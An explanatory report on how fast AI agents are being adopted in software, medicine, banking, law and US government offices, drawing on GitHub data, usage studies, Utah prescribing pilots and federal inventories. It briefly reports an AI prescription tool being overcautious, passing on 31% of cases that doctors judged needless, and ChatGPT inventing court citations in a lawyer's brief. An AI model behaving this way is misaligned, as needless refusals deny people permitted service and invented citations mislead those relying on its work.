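Researchers can check figures from the companies that sell agents against data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Coding agents often leave traces in a project, such as a file of instructions for the agent or a line naming it as co-author of a change. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched for these traces in 128,018 active projects, each with at least 5,000 lines of code.

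The researchers found traces of agents in 22.2% of the projects by 21 February 2026. Programmers can switch off or delete these traces, so the researchers also made a higher estimate. Among projects whose files showed that an agent had been used, only 61% also had a change that named one. Assuming that the same proportion of use was visible in the remaining projects raises the total to 28.7%, which the researchers call a very rough approximation. They also checked hundreds of the traces by hand and found few false alarms.

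Adoption was very fast, given that most coding agents had been on sale for about a year or less. But a project counts as an adopter even if only one contributor used an agent once. In the median project with at least one agent-assisted change, agents had helped with only 6.7% of the changes since adoption.

Larger projects were more likely to have adopted an agent but tended to use it for a smaller share of their changes, much like the large firms in the ChatGPT Enterprise data. Age made a bigger difference than size. Files or settings revealed an agent in 26.4% of the youngest tenth of projects, compared with 8.0% of the oldest tenth. This could be a bad sign for agent adoption in institutions that depend on legacy systems (old software, equipment or paper procedures). But people who work on old projects may also have old habits, and the data can't separate the effect of those habits from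 the effect of old code.

Organisations differed a great deal. Such files or settings appeared in 25.8% of Microsoft's projects, 9.9% of Google's and 2.3% of those at HashiCorp, a software company. All 48 projects of ioBroker, a home-automation group, had them. All of these organisations write software and could get the same agents, so much of the variation must come from their own choices and circumstances. Microsoft has a particular reason to use agents because it sells one.

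Agent adoption on GitHub slowed in the autumn of 2025 and then picked up sharply at the start of 2026, about when separate data show ChatGPT Enterprise use speeding up. Robbes and colleagues connect this change with the more capable models released in late 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, later reported that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

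This growth is poor evidence of how soon hospitals or banks will use agents. Open-source programmers can often start using an agent without asking a legal department, and others can inspect the agent's work before it goes into the product.

### Agents outside software

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a wider range of work. It draws on 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) made through the service that customers use to build Claude into their own software. Nearly half were in software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

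Counting actions overstates software development's share of agent use, because a coding task can involve dozens of small edits while answering a customer may take only two or three actions. The Codex study counts people instead, but its sample may still lean toward programmers because Codex began as a programming tool.

| Main type of work | Codex users on business plans | Codex users on personal plans |
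|---|---|---|
| Health care and life sciences | 1% | 2% |
| Finance and accounting | 1% | 1% |
| Law and policy | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Neither method measures a whole sector well, but finance accounts for only a small share of agent use in both, as do health care and law in the Codex figures. The Census survey, by contrast, found above-average use of AI in health care. This difference is consistent with the suspicion that clinics mostly use AI to produce text. The Codex figures give no share for government because they are categorized by type of work rather than by employer.

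A hospital might also buy an agent as part of its records software. The Codex data would not include that agent, and Anthropic's sample would include it only if the supplier used Claude through Anthropic's own service.

In Anthropic's sample, one group of agents that retrieved patients' medical records for users scored 3.2 out of 10 for autonomy, while agents trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7. The low score for medical records is consistent with hospitals' preference for read-only access. However, Claude assigned the scores, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether all of the actions were real or some were tests.

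### How much people delegate

The median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This is a form of capability overhang, the gap between what available AI could do and what people use it for.

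The argument relies partly on a comparison with tests by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do. METR estimated that one Claude model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison can't show how large the overhang is, and Anthropic warns that the figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic measured how long the agent ran, so an agent might finish five hours of human work in 20 minutes.

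Changes in users' behaviour are better evidence. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Since new and experienced users can choose the same models, experience seems to affect how much people delegate. Some of the difference may instead arise because people who distrust the agent give up before they reach 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still watching its work.

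The product affects how much people delegate to AI, even when the model stays the same. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. On a five-point scale, an AI classifier rated autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code overall, and 0.26 points higher among sessions that used the same family of models. People may choose Claude Code for work they already want to hand over, so the product probably doesn't cause the whole difference. But a better model alone may not lead chatbot users to delegate.

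Full delegation was still uncommon in Anthropic's sample of tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. If institutions give agents harder work, checking every step will become less practical.

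### Agents for consumers

A small share of individuals use Codex, which fits other signs that consumers are taking up agents more slowly than chatbots. This is weak evidence, though, because Codex was designed for work.

A better test would be a browser agent, which visits websites and clicks buttons on the user's behalf. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2025 study of one from Perplexity, an AI search company. The study found that early use was spread across productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel. Anthropic summarises the same study as showing that productivity and learning dominate. So people do have personal uses for agents, although shopping and booking trips don't seem to be the main ones. The study describes Perplexity's users, so it doesn't show how many other people want an agent.

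Claude usage also suggests that people mostly use agents for work. Anthropic reports that the personal share of chat and Cowork conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. Personal use is less common in Claude Code.

### AI laboratories

AI companies have adopted their own agents fastest. By January 2026, engineers at OpenAI had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, but legal and recruiting staff barely used it. Codex's share of AI use in departments like these reached about 20% by early April and 75% within another month. By June it was above 90% in almost every department.

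Few employers could copy these conditions. OpenAI's staff know the technology well, can use it without limits, attended training sessions as part of a company-wide push, and had no outside vendor to negotiate with. But legal staff made little use of Codex until it had been available for about nine months, which suggests that some delay remains even when most of the usual obstacles are gone. Early versions worked only through typed commands, which made them awkward for non-programmers.

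Johnston and colleagues write that outside organisations' usage in June 2026 looked much like OpenAI's own in the second half of 2025, which would put those organisations roughly six to twelve months behind. They could take longer than that to reach OpenAI's current level if Codex also spreads more slowly among their staff.

Between November 2025 and June 2026, the amount of text that OpenAI's median legal employee generated with AI each month, measured in output tokens, rose 13-fold, and the median researcher's rose more than 50-fold. The legal department probably did not do 13 times as much legal work. Anthropic has some evidence on results among its own staff. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate is weaker evidence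 than an outside assessment would be.

The amount of work employees gave Codex varied widely at OpenAI, even after nearly everyone had adopted it. On 11 June, the median employee had Codex work for 2.5 hours. The heaviest 1% of users each ran at least 71 hours of agent work in an average day by using several agents at once.

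## Cases from medicine, banking and law

Even inside OpenAI, legal staff were slow to adopt Codex. Hospitals, banks and law firms also have to deal with regulators, insurers and outside vendors. Usage records can't show which of these delays an agent's adoption, but the history of a single product often can, because reviews, permits and contracts leave dated documents.

Readers can't tell from such histories how typical they are. Reporters tend to cover products that fail badly or need a special permit, whereas a hospital that turns down an agent after one meeting leaves no public record. The best-documented cases also come mostly from the United States, which has its own ways of paying for medicine and licensing professionals. Cases are therefore better for explaining how delays arise than for estimating their average length.

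### From working model to routine use

LumineticsCore is software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised it in 2018. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system.

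The developer of a product like this first has to validate it by testing it on patients whose data the model did not learn from, and then apply to the FDA. About 97% of the AI devices on the FDA's list in late 2023 had taken the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety. LumineticsCore had no such predecessor, so its maker used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk.

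Ordinary 510(k) applications cleared in the second quarter of 2026 took a median of 170.5 days, according to *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a review by another consultancy, Innolitics. The two De Novo authorisations that quarter took 328 and 485 days.

Authorisation allows a company to sell its product, but each hospital still has to buy it, check its security, connect it to patients' records and test it locally. At Duke, the trial and security review of Scout together took about eight months. A hospital's own checks can therefore take longer than the FDA's review of an ordinary device.

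Someone also has to pay for medical AI. By mid-2024 the FDA's list contained roughly 900 AI devices, but Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, had set a payment for only about ten of them. Part of the reason is that Medicare pays for a clinician's work, expenses and liability at each visit, whereas autonomous software costs a lot to develop and very little to run each additional time. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) that a fee for each use could increase use and spending without a clear benefit to patients.

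In July 2026, Medicare's administrators proposed a separate payment category for clinical software. It would cover 21 billing codes in 2027, including codes for software that reads retinal images for diabetic eye disease. The payment rules for this kind of product were still changing eight years after the FDA authorised LumineticsCore.

Liability is harder to settle for an autonomous product than for most medical software, because no doctor reads the image who can be held accountable for a missed diagnosis. The clinic will therefore want the vendor to agree in advance who pays.

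The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as anyone uses the product. Manufacturers recalled 5.8% of the 691 AI devices in one study that IntuitionLabs cites, mostly because of software defects. Updates are a particular problem for AI because a developer may want to retrain its model after the FDA has reviewed it. Since December 2024, final FDA guidance has let companies get planned changes approved along with the original device, but only about a tenth of the AI devices authorised in 2025 came with such a plan.

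### Radiology

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after an update that the FDA's *CDRH New* dates to 4 September 2026. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete, because staff compile it by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* counts 1,164 radiology devices among the 1,524 on the list at the end of March, or 76%. Radiology's share was about the same among authorisations in the first half of 2026.

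In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. By the end of that year, the FDA had authorised 60 AI devices of all kinds. Radiologists still read scans, although the total number of authorised devices has since grown about 27-fold.

One reason is that the FDA authorises a device for a stated use, which is usually much narrower than a radiologist's job. A tool might measure a tumour or flag scans that could show a stroke. A radiologist looks at the whole image, notices things nobody asked about, compares it with earlier scans and explains the result to other doctors. A hospital would need many separate tools to cover all of this work, and no tool exists for some of it.

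The 510(k) route probably reinforces this, because a new device must have the same intended use as its predecessor. A company that bases its application on an assistant for radiologists gets permission to sell another assistant. Replacing the radiologist would be a different intended use, so the company would need a slower route and more evidence.

That evidence is scarce. Data from a randomised trial were reported for only 1.6% of the 691 devices (about 11), and patient outcomes for fewer than 1%. The tools may still work well, but a radiologist who can't tell when one is wrong has to read the scan anyway, which removes much of the saving. Companies also have little reason to pay for a trial when they can get clearance without one.

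The list also doesn't measure how much hospitals use these devices, since it counts the products that companies are allowed to sell. Medicare's roughly ten separate payments are a poor measure of use too, because a hospital can buy a tool from its own budget if it expects to save staff time. But with so few of these payments, most manufacturers couldn't count on one to support sales.

Agents are at a much earlier stage. A review of 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024 found no large language models among them. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the FDA was still asking for comments, due by 19 October 2026, on how to assess generative and agentic devices. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic agent therefore can't yet be sure what tests the FDA will require.

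### Epic's sepsis tool

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly, so software that predicts it could save lives. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, built a prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

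The problem was that the model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old records this strongly predicts sepsis, because doctors prescribe those drugs when they suspect the disease. It is useless for a patient whose sepsis nobody has noticed yet, which is when a prediction would help most. Part of the model's test score therefore came from repeating what doctors had already worked out.

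Simplicity alone gives little protection against this mistake, which the essay attributes to complex models with unrestricted inputs. A simple model would have made the same mistake if it had used the same fact. A better safeguard is to run the software on current patients, without showing anyone the alerts, and compare its predictions with later diagnoses.

The sepsis case supports testing at each hospital, but it doesn't justify a delay of years. A hospital would need only about 100 sepsis cases to see that a tool was missing most of them. Rarer errors take longer to find. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 cases, a hospital that tests it on 1,000 patients still has a 37% chance of seeing no such mistake.

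### AI that drafts doctors' notes

Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, have spread much more easily. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* describes them as one of the fastest-spreading AI tools in health care. Pennic (2026), in *Utah Becomes First State to Approve AI System for Prescription Renewals*, puts adoption at 79%, though it is unclear whether that refers to doctors or health systems.

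In a randomised trial of 238 doctors at UCLA Health, published in 2025, those with access to a scribe used it in only about three visits in ten, which suggests that doctors use scribes less often than the 79% figure implies. One of the two products tested cut note-writing time by about 10% compared with having no scribe, while the other made no clear difference. Many doctors nevertheless say that scribes reduce burnout and paperwork, and they may value not having to type during a visit even if they finish work no earlier.

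Scribes can skip several of the steps that LumineticsCore needed:

- **Clearance:** The FDA regulates only some health software as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, and companies generally sell scribes without its authorisation.
- **Payment:** The clinic bills for the visit as usual, so nobody has to create a new payment. Insurers and regulators even worry that scribes raise bills by recording more diagnoses and more complex care.
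- **Liability:** The doctor signs the note and remains responsible for it, as before.
- **Proof:** The doctor was in the room and can correct each draft, so a clinic can start before it knows the error rate.

A clinic still has to buy an AI scribe, protect the recordings and connect the software to its records. A tired doctor may also sign a draft without reading it closely. But a wrong sentence in a draft does no harm until somebody relies on it. An agent such as Hyperscribe needs more checking in advance because it updates the chart itself.

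### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah has gone further than other states in letting AI make medical decisions. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah temporarily waived its own rules for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The state can't waive federal law, so the pilot also depends on the FDA, which has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

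Doctronic's AI asks patients about their health and can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the other terms. In the first phase, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the AI may send renewals to the pharmacist directly. A licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription, and the company must have malpractice insurance or show that it can cover the cost itself. Patients keep their usual right to sue.

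Doctronic avoids one of the slowest steps in adopting AI in a hospital because it runs its own online service. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the pilot should depend on access to the health records that patients' regular doctors keep. Without those records, the AI has to rely more on prescription histories and patients' own answers.

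Doctronic's AI prescription renewal pilot in Utah began with a phase in which a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, and it was still in that phase seven months later, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Yet when the pilot began, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described it as renewing prescriptions without a doctor's involvement. A count of announcements would therefore have recorded autonomous prescribing at least seven months before it happened.

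In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

The 91% figure is the better guide to how the AI would do alone, because the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had hesitated. That second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review. The AI was sometimes too cautious as well. Doctors thought 31% of the cases it passed to them didn't need to be passed on.

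Other Utah pilots have explicit thresholds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion Health, which also renews prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Nolla Health needs at least 95%, and its AI must never miss a case that should go straight to a doctor. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of both companies' agreement thresholds, while its 97% would meet only Nolla's. Before the launch, Doctronic had reported that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That was a different task, but the higher figure is another reason to be wary of a company's own tests.

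In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board said it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgement. The state refused, but later removed two drugs from the list and made the conditions stricter. To reach the second phase, Doctronic now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions in each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total, so rarely prescribed groups may take much longer. The first agreement ran until October 2026, and continuing the pilot after that required a new decision by the state.

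Nolla's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets AI start a treatment. Its app examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes from a list of eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors check prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. They review the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, and then a monthly sample of at least 10%. Starting a treatment is a bigger decision than renewing one, but Nolla may therefore reach real autonomy before Doctronic does, probably because the worst common side effects of its treatments are redness, dryness and peeling.

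### Banks

Banks have let software make decisions for decades. For 15 years, the main US guidance on such software was SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter. In it, regulators told banks to keep a list of their models, have people independent of the developers test them, and compare their predictions with outcomes. Regulators didn't forbid any kind of model, but examiners could criticise a bank for using one it couldn't justify.

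This approach suits older statistical models better than agents. The Knight essay finds that most systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, including insurance risk models, still use simple methods such as regression. A regression gives the same answer to the same application every time, and a tester can see how much each fact affects that answer. An agent may take different steps on two similar applications, and its supplier may replace the underlying model after the bank has tested the agent.

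On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, with guidance that ties the amount of checking a model gets to the risk it poses. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the regulators withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

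The new guidance covers conventional AI but leaves out generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 11-7 never banned agents, so the exclusion doesn't lift a ban, but it does leave banks without an agreed standard to meet. American Banker reports that banks have to settle many of the questions about agents themselves. A bank that wants an agent to approve loans now has less guidance than one that uses a regression. The regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), so more specific guidance may follow.

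The best figures on how much bank AI acts alone come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. In it, 75% of firms used AI, and 55% of reported uses involved some automated decision-making. The Stack reports that 24% of those, or about 13% of all uses, could make a range of decisions but needed a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. Most uses were of low importance to the firm, for example because they affected few customers.

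These figures are two years old, and the two regulators are working on a new survey. More recent evidence points to wider use of agents. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them some autonomy. That would be about 58% of all firms, which doesn't contradict the 2% because the earlier figure is a share of AI uses. A bank with one autonomous agent among its 50 AI systems would fit both figures. "Autonomy" may also include sorting emails, which is much less consequential than approving loans.

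### Lawyers

US lawyers can use AI for much of their work, including research and drafting. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised them that they could use generative AI if they understood its limits, protected clients' information and checked its output appropriately.

Lawyers can't pass responsibility for their work to AI. In federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. States also generally bar anyone without a licence from representing another person in court, so a client can't hire an AI agent as a lawyer.

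Among OpenAI's business customers, legal staff relied on Codex far less than engineers did, as these rules would lead us to expect. But the rules may not be the main cause. Engineers had an agent designed for their work, and some lawyers use specialist legal products that OpenAI's data would not include.

It is also hard to show that an AI lawyer is good enough. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but the Knight essay argues that the exam overemphasises knowledge of the law, which language models are good at, and neglects skills that are harder to test. Sorting requests by area of law has clear right answers, but good lawyers can disagree about how to write a filing. A filing is also harder to check afterwards than a diagnosis, because a hospital can eventually find out whether a patient had sepsis, while losing a case doesn't show that the filing was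 bad.

### Prohibition, liability and proof

Three different barriers cause these delays, though people often attribute them all to regulation. A legal prohibition stops an institution from using a system, however well it works. Liability allows the institution to use the system but makes somebody pay for any harm it does. Lack of proof means nobody knows well enough how often the system fails.

| Use | Legal prohibition | Who answers for harm | Proof that it works |
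|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting doctors' notes | None specific | The doctor who signs | The doctor checks each draft |
| Radiology tools | None for the stated use, once authorised | Mainly the doctor who reads the scan | Few randomised trials |
| Renewing prescriptions in Utah | Waived by the state for a limited time | A named doctor and the company | 91% agreement with doctors |
| Bank agents | None specific | The bank | Each bank sets its own tests |
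| Representing a client in court | Yes, without a licence | The lawyer who signs | No agreed test |

Utah comes closest to testing what happens when a government lifts the prohibition. Seven months after the waiver, Doctronic still needed a doctor to authorise every prescription renewal, so the old law was not the only obstacle. The test is imperfect because the state made proof a condition of the waiver. Without conditions, Doctronic might have dropped the reviews much sooner, or its insurer might have insisted on them.

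Liability can slow adoption even where the rules seem clear. Utah's agreements give companies no protection from lawsuits, but the Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello considers Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's responsibility for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Insurance may not solve the problem for other institutions. American Banker cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies leave large gaps in cover. The growth rate is high partly because very few people used generative AI in 2021. The gaps in cover matter more, because a bank would have to pay for some of an agent's mistakes itself.

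The three barriers also reinforce one another. Legislators are reluctant to lift a ban, and insurers struggle to price a policy, without knowing how often a system fails, but nobody can collect that information from ordinary use while the ban is in force. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its agreements are mainly meant to gather this evidence. About three months into the pilot, its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had left most measures of patients' outcomes for later phases.

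## Cases from government offices and their paperwork

Utah had to waive its own rules before AI could renew prescriptions there. A government often needs nobody else's permission to change its own paperwork, but the change can still take decades. In early 2008, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal employees' pensions, began a project to computerise retirement applications. It abandoned the project before the end of the year, and several later attempts also failed. OPM's *Welcome to The Office* gives 30 June 2026 as the "Last Day of Paper".

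### How a federal employee retires

For decades, retirement applications travelled by post. The retiree filled in forms, the HR office at the retiree's agency added an employment record, and a payroll provider added a pay history. The papers then went to a former limestone mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania, where about 600 employees processed claims by hand, according to OPM's *200 Feet Underground* (2025). OPM's director, Kupor, writes in *We're Going Back… to the Mine (not to Abu Dhabi)* (2025) that staff used Excel to help calculate each pension from these papers. About 20% of applications had a problem, such as a missing signature or divorce decree, and the corrections also came by post.

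The new Online Retirement Application gives everyone involved the same electronic record. It is conventional software rather than an AI agent, but it shows how long each step takes. The times below come from *Peeling the Onion on Federal Retirement Processing* (Kupor, 2026). The last column adds what an agent would need in order to do each step.

| Step | Average time, January 2026 | What an agent would need |
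|---|---|---|
| Retiree completes the application | 14 days | The retiree's documents and signature |
| HR office adds the employment record | 60 days | Access to that agency's personnel files |
| Payroll provider adds the pay history | 51 days | Access to the provider's system |
| OPM reviews the case and sets the pension | Under 40 days | Any older files, and authority to decide |

Processing a US federal retirement application takes about 160 days. An AI agent that instantly did the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) share of the work would shorten that by at most 40 days. Most of the remaining time passes in offices that OPM doesn't run. Some of the 160 days can pass before retirees stop working, since they can start an application early.

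Current language models can probably read the forms and do the arithmetic, but an agent can't supply a divorce decree that the retiree hasn't sent. To fetch the pay history, it would need access to the systems of about five major payroll providers, and each provider would have to trust software that another agency controls. Some older records exist only on paper. The mine holds 400 million sheets, and OPM still employs runners to bring files to the staff who answer enquiries.

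Unusual cases, such as a pension that includes a survivor's benefit or credit for military service, are another difficulty. OPM has gradually added types of cases to the online system, because somebody has to turn each set of rules into software. Experienced staff may also know exceptions that nobody has written down. Federal law entitles a retiree to a written decision and, eventually, an appeal to an independent board, so an agent would have to leave a record that an official could defend months later.

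One of OPM's most promising changes needs no AI. In June 2026, OPM announced that it would stop waiting for payroll information, which often arrived 30 to 45 days after a person retired. If OPM receives a complete application from the retiree and the HR office by the retiree's last day of work, it promises to approve a first payment within seven days and correct the amount later. OPM's managers had to accept that some first payments would be wrong, and an agent couldn't have made that decision for them.

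### What changed when the paper went

Federal retirement claims kept arriving on paper after several announcements that paper filing would end. Government Executive (2025) reports that agencies served by two payroll providers had to apply online from 2 June 2025. In November 2025, only 7,833 of nearly 24,000 claims arrived digitally, according to FedManager's *Federal Retirement Backlog Triples; OPM Says Digital Processing Helping*. In September 2026, more than two months after the Last Day of Paper, about one new claim in six was still on paper.

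That last figure comes from My Federal Retirement's *OPM Retirement Backlog Falls Below 10,000 in September 2026* (2026), which also reports that OPM took an average of 56 days to process digital cases that month and 149 days to process paper ones. The software probably accounts for only part of the difference, because the remaining paper cases may be older or more complicated, and the online system couldn't handle every type of case at first.

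ExecutiveGov reports that Kupor blames the delays on outdated technology and cumbersome rules rather than a lack of staff. House Democrats disagree, and Nextgov/FCW's *House Dems* (2026) describes a warning from the office of OPM's inspector general that staff losses would make the delays worse. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, calculates that staffing fell by 16% in OPM's retirement division and by 49% in its technology office between the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years.

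OPM's output supports Kupor, at least for the part of the process that OPM controls. It completed about 178,600 claims in fiscal year 2026, or nearly 15,000 a month, compared with a historical average of about 8,000. But it also brought in extra people and paid staff incentives during the rush. The HR and payroll steps look more like a staffing problem. Each normally took up to about two weeks, but in January 2026, after many people had left the government, they averaged 60 and 51 days even with the online system.

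The rebuilt system grew from about 500 applications in May 2025 to more than 155,000 by the end of June 2026. Failed projects therefore caused part of the earlier delay of nearly two decades, and another office that starts today does not have to take as long.

### The federal inventory of AI uses

US agencies other than the Defense Department and intelligence agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 41 agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the government's data file, gives the number of entries at each stage. The last row shows the remaining entries.

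| Stage | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| No recognised stage | 338 | 9% |

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* instead reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 uses. That equals the sum of the pilot, deployed and unlabelled rows, so the higher figure seems to include every entry without a stage as if it were in use.

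The total number of disclosed federal AI uses grew by 69% in a year, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). NASA accounted for more than a quarter of the increase, going from 18 entries to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported and that its actual use hadn't changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

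Agencies classed 445 uses, or 12%, as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is the main basis for a decision or action with serious consequences for people. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these and the Department of Health and Human Services only two, although the health department has more AI uses overall. Agencies can avoid the label by arguing that a person makes the final decision. They made this or a similar argument for another 110 uses, which they presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not.

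Agencies reported an established way to appeal for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. However, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires an answer only once a use is fully deployed, so some of the missing answers were not required. Among the deployed high-impact uses, Brookings found that more than 85% lacked some of the required risk information. Either agencies are putting AI into important decisions before they finish the safeguards, or they are completing the safeguards and not reporting them.

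The published breakdowns don't separate agents from chat tools. Surveys do, but their results conflict. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) cites a survey in which 15% of federal technology executives said their agencies had implemented agents and 53% said they were exploring or piloting them. FedTech's *How Agentic AI in Government Can Transform Federal Operations* (2026) cites another in which 82% of government organisations had deployed agents. ServiceNow sponsored the first survey and Salesforce the second, and both sell agents. The lower figure is easier to believe because it separates pilots from finished projects, and its sponsor had no reason to want it low.

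The inventory also undercounts chat tools. OMB lets an agency group together common office uses, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and generating code, so one entry may cover thousands of users. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025.

### Pilots that don't become routine

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) follows 1,332 uses that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 lists.

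| Stage in 2024 | Deployed in 2025 | Still at the same stage | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment (543 uses) | 14% | 50% | 24% |
| Pilot (171 uses) | 30% | 36% | 17% |

A project in development was therefore more likely to have been retired a year later than to be in use. If pilots continued to be deployed at the same yearly rate, an agency would need about two years to deploy half of them, even if it cancelled none. Retirement isn't always failure, since an agency may replace a small tool with a better one. The figures also leave out uses that the researchers couldn't match between the two lists, and those may have done better or worse.

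Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes, while 70% were piloting or planning it. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the lack of any systematic way to share lessons from pilots and found few examples of successful large-scale adoption.

The committee gave old technology as a major reason. An estimated 28% of central government systems in 2024 were legacy systems, and 21 of the 72 highest-risk ones still had no funding for repairs. The committee also warned that data locked in legacy systems was often of poor quality. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent that decides a claim has to rely on the department's data, while a chatbot can draft a letter without it.

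Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of deployed federal AI uses for which agencies gave details, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. Agencies may be able to build a prototype themselves but need outside help to run it every day. Newer projects may also rely more on agencies' own staff.

### Buying and authorising the software

A federal agency that wants to use AI over the internet generally needs two security approvals. FedRAMP, a government-wide programme, authorises the cloud service. The agency then grants its own authorisation to operate, which covers how it will use the service and with what data. FedRAMP has often taken a year or more, and the agency's review can add months.

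Agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what AI will cost and what it will be able to do by then. If an agency wants to survey the public about a new tool, approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act can take six to nine months. Some of these steps can run in parallel, so adding their times together would overstate the total delay.

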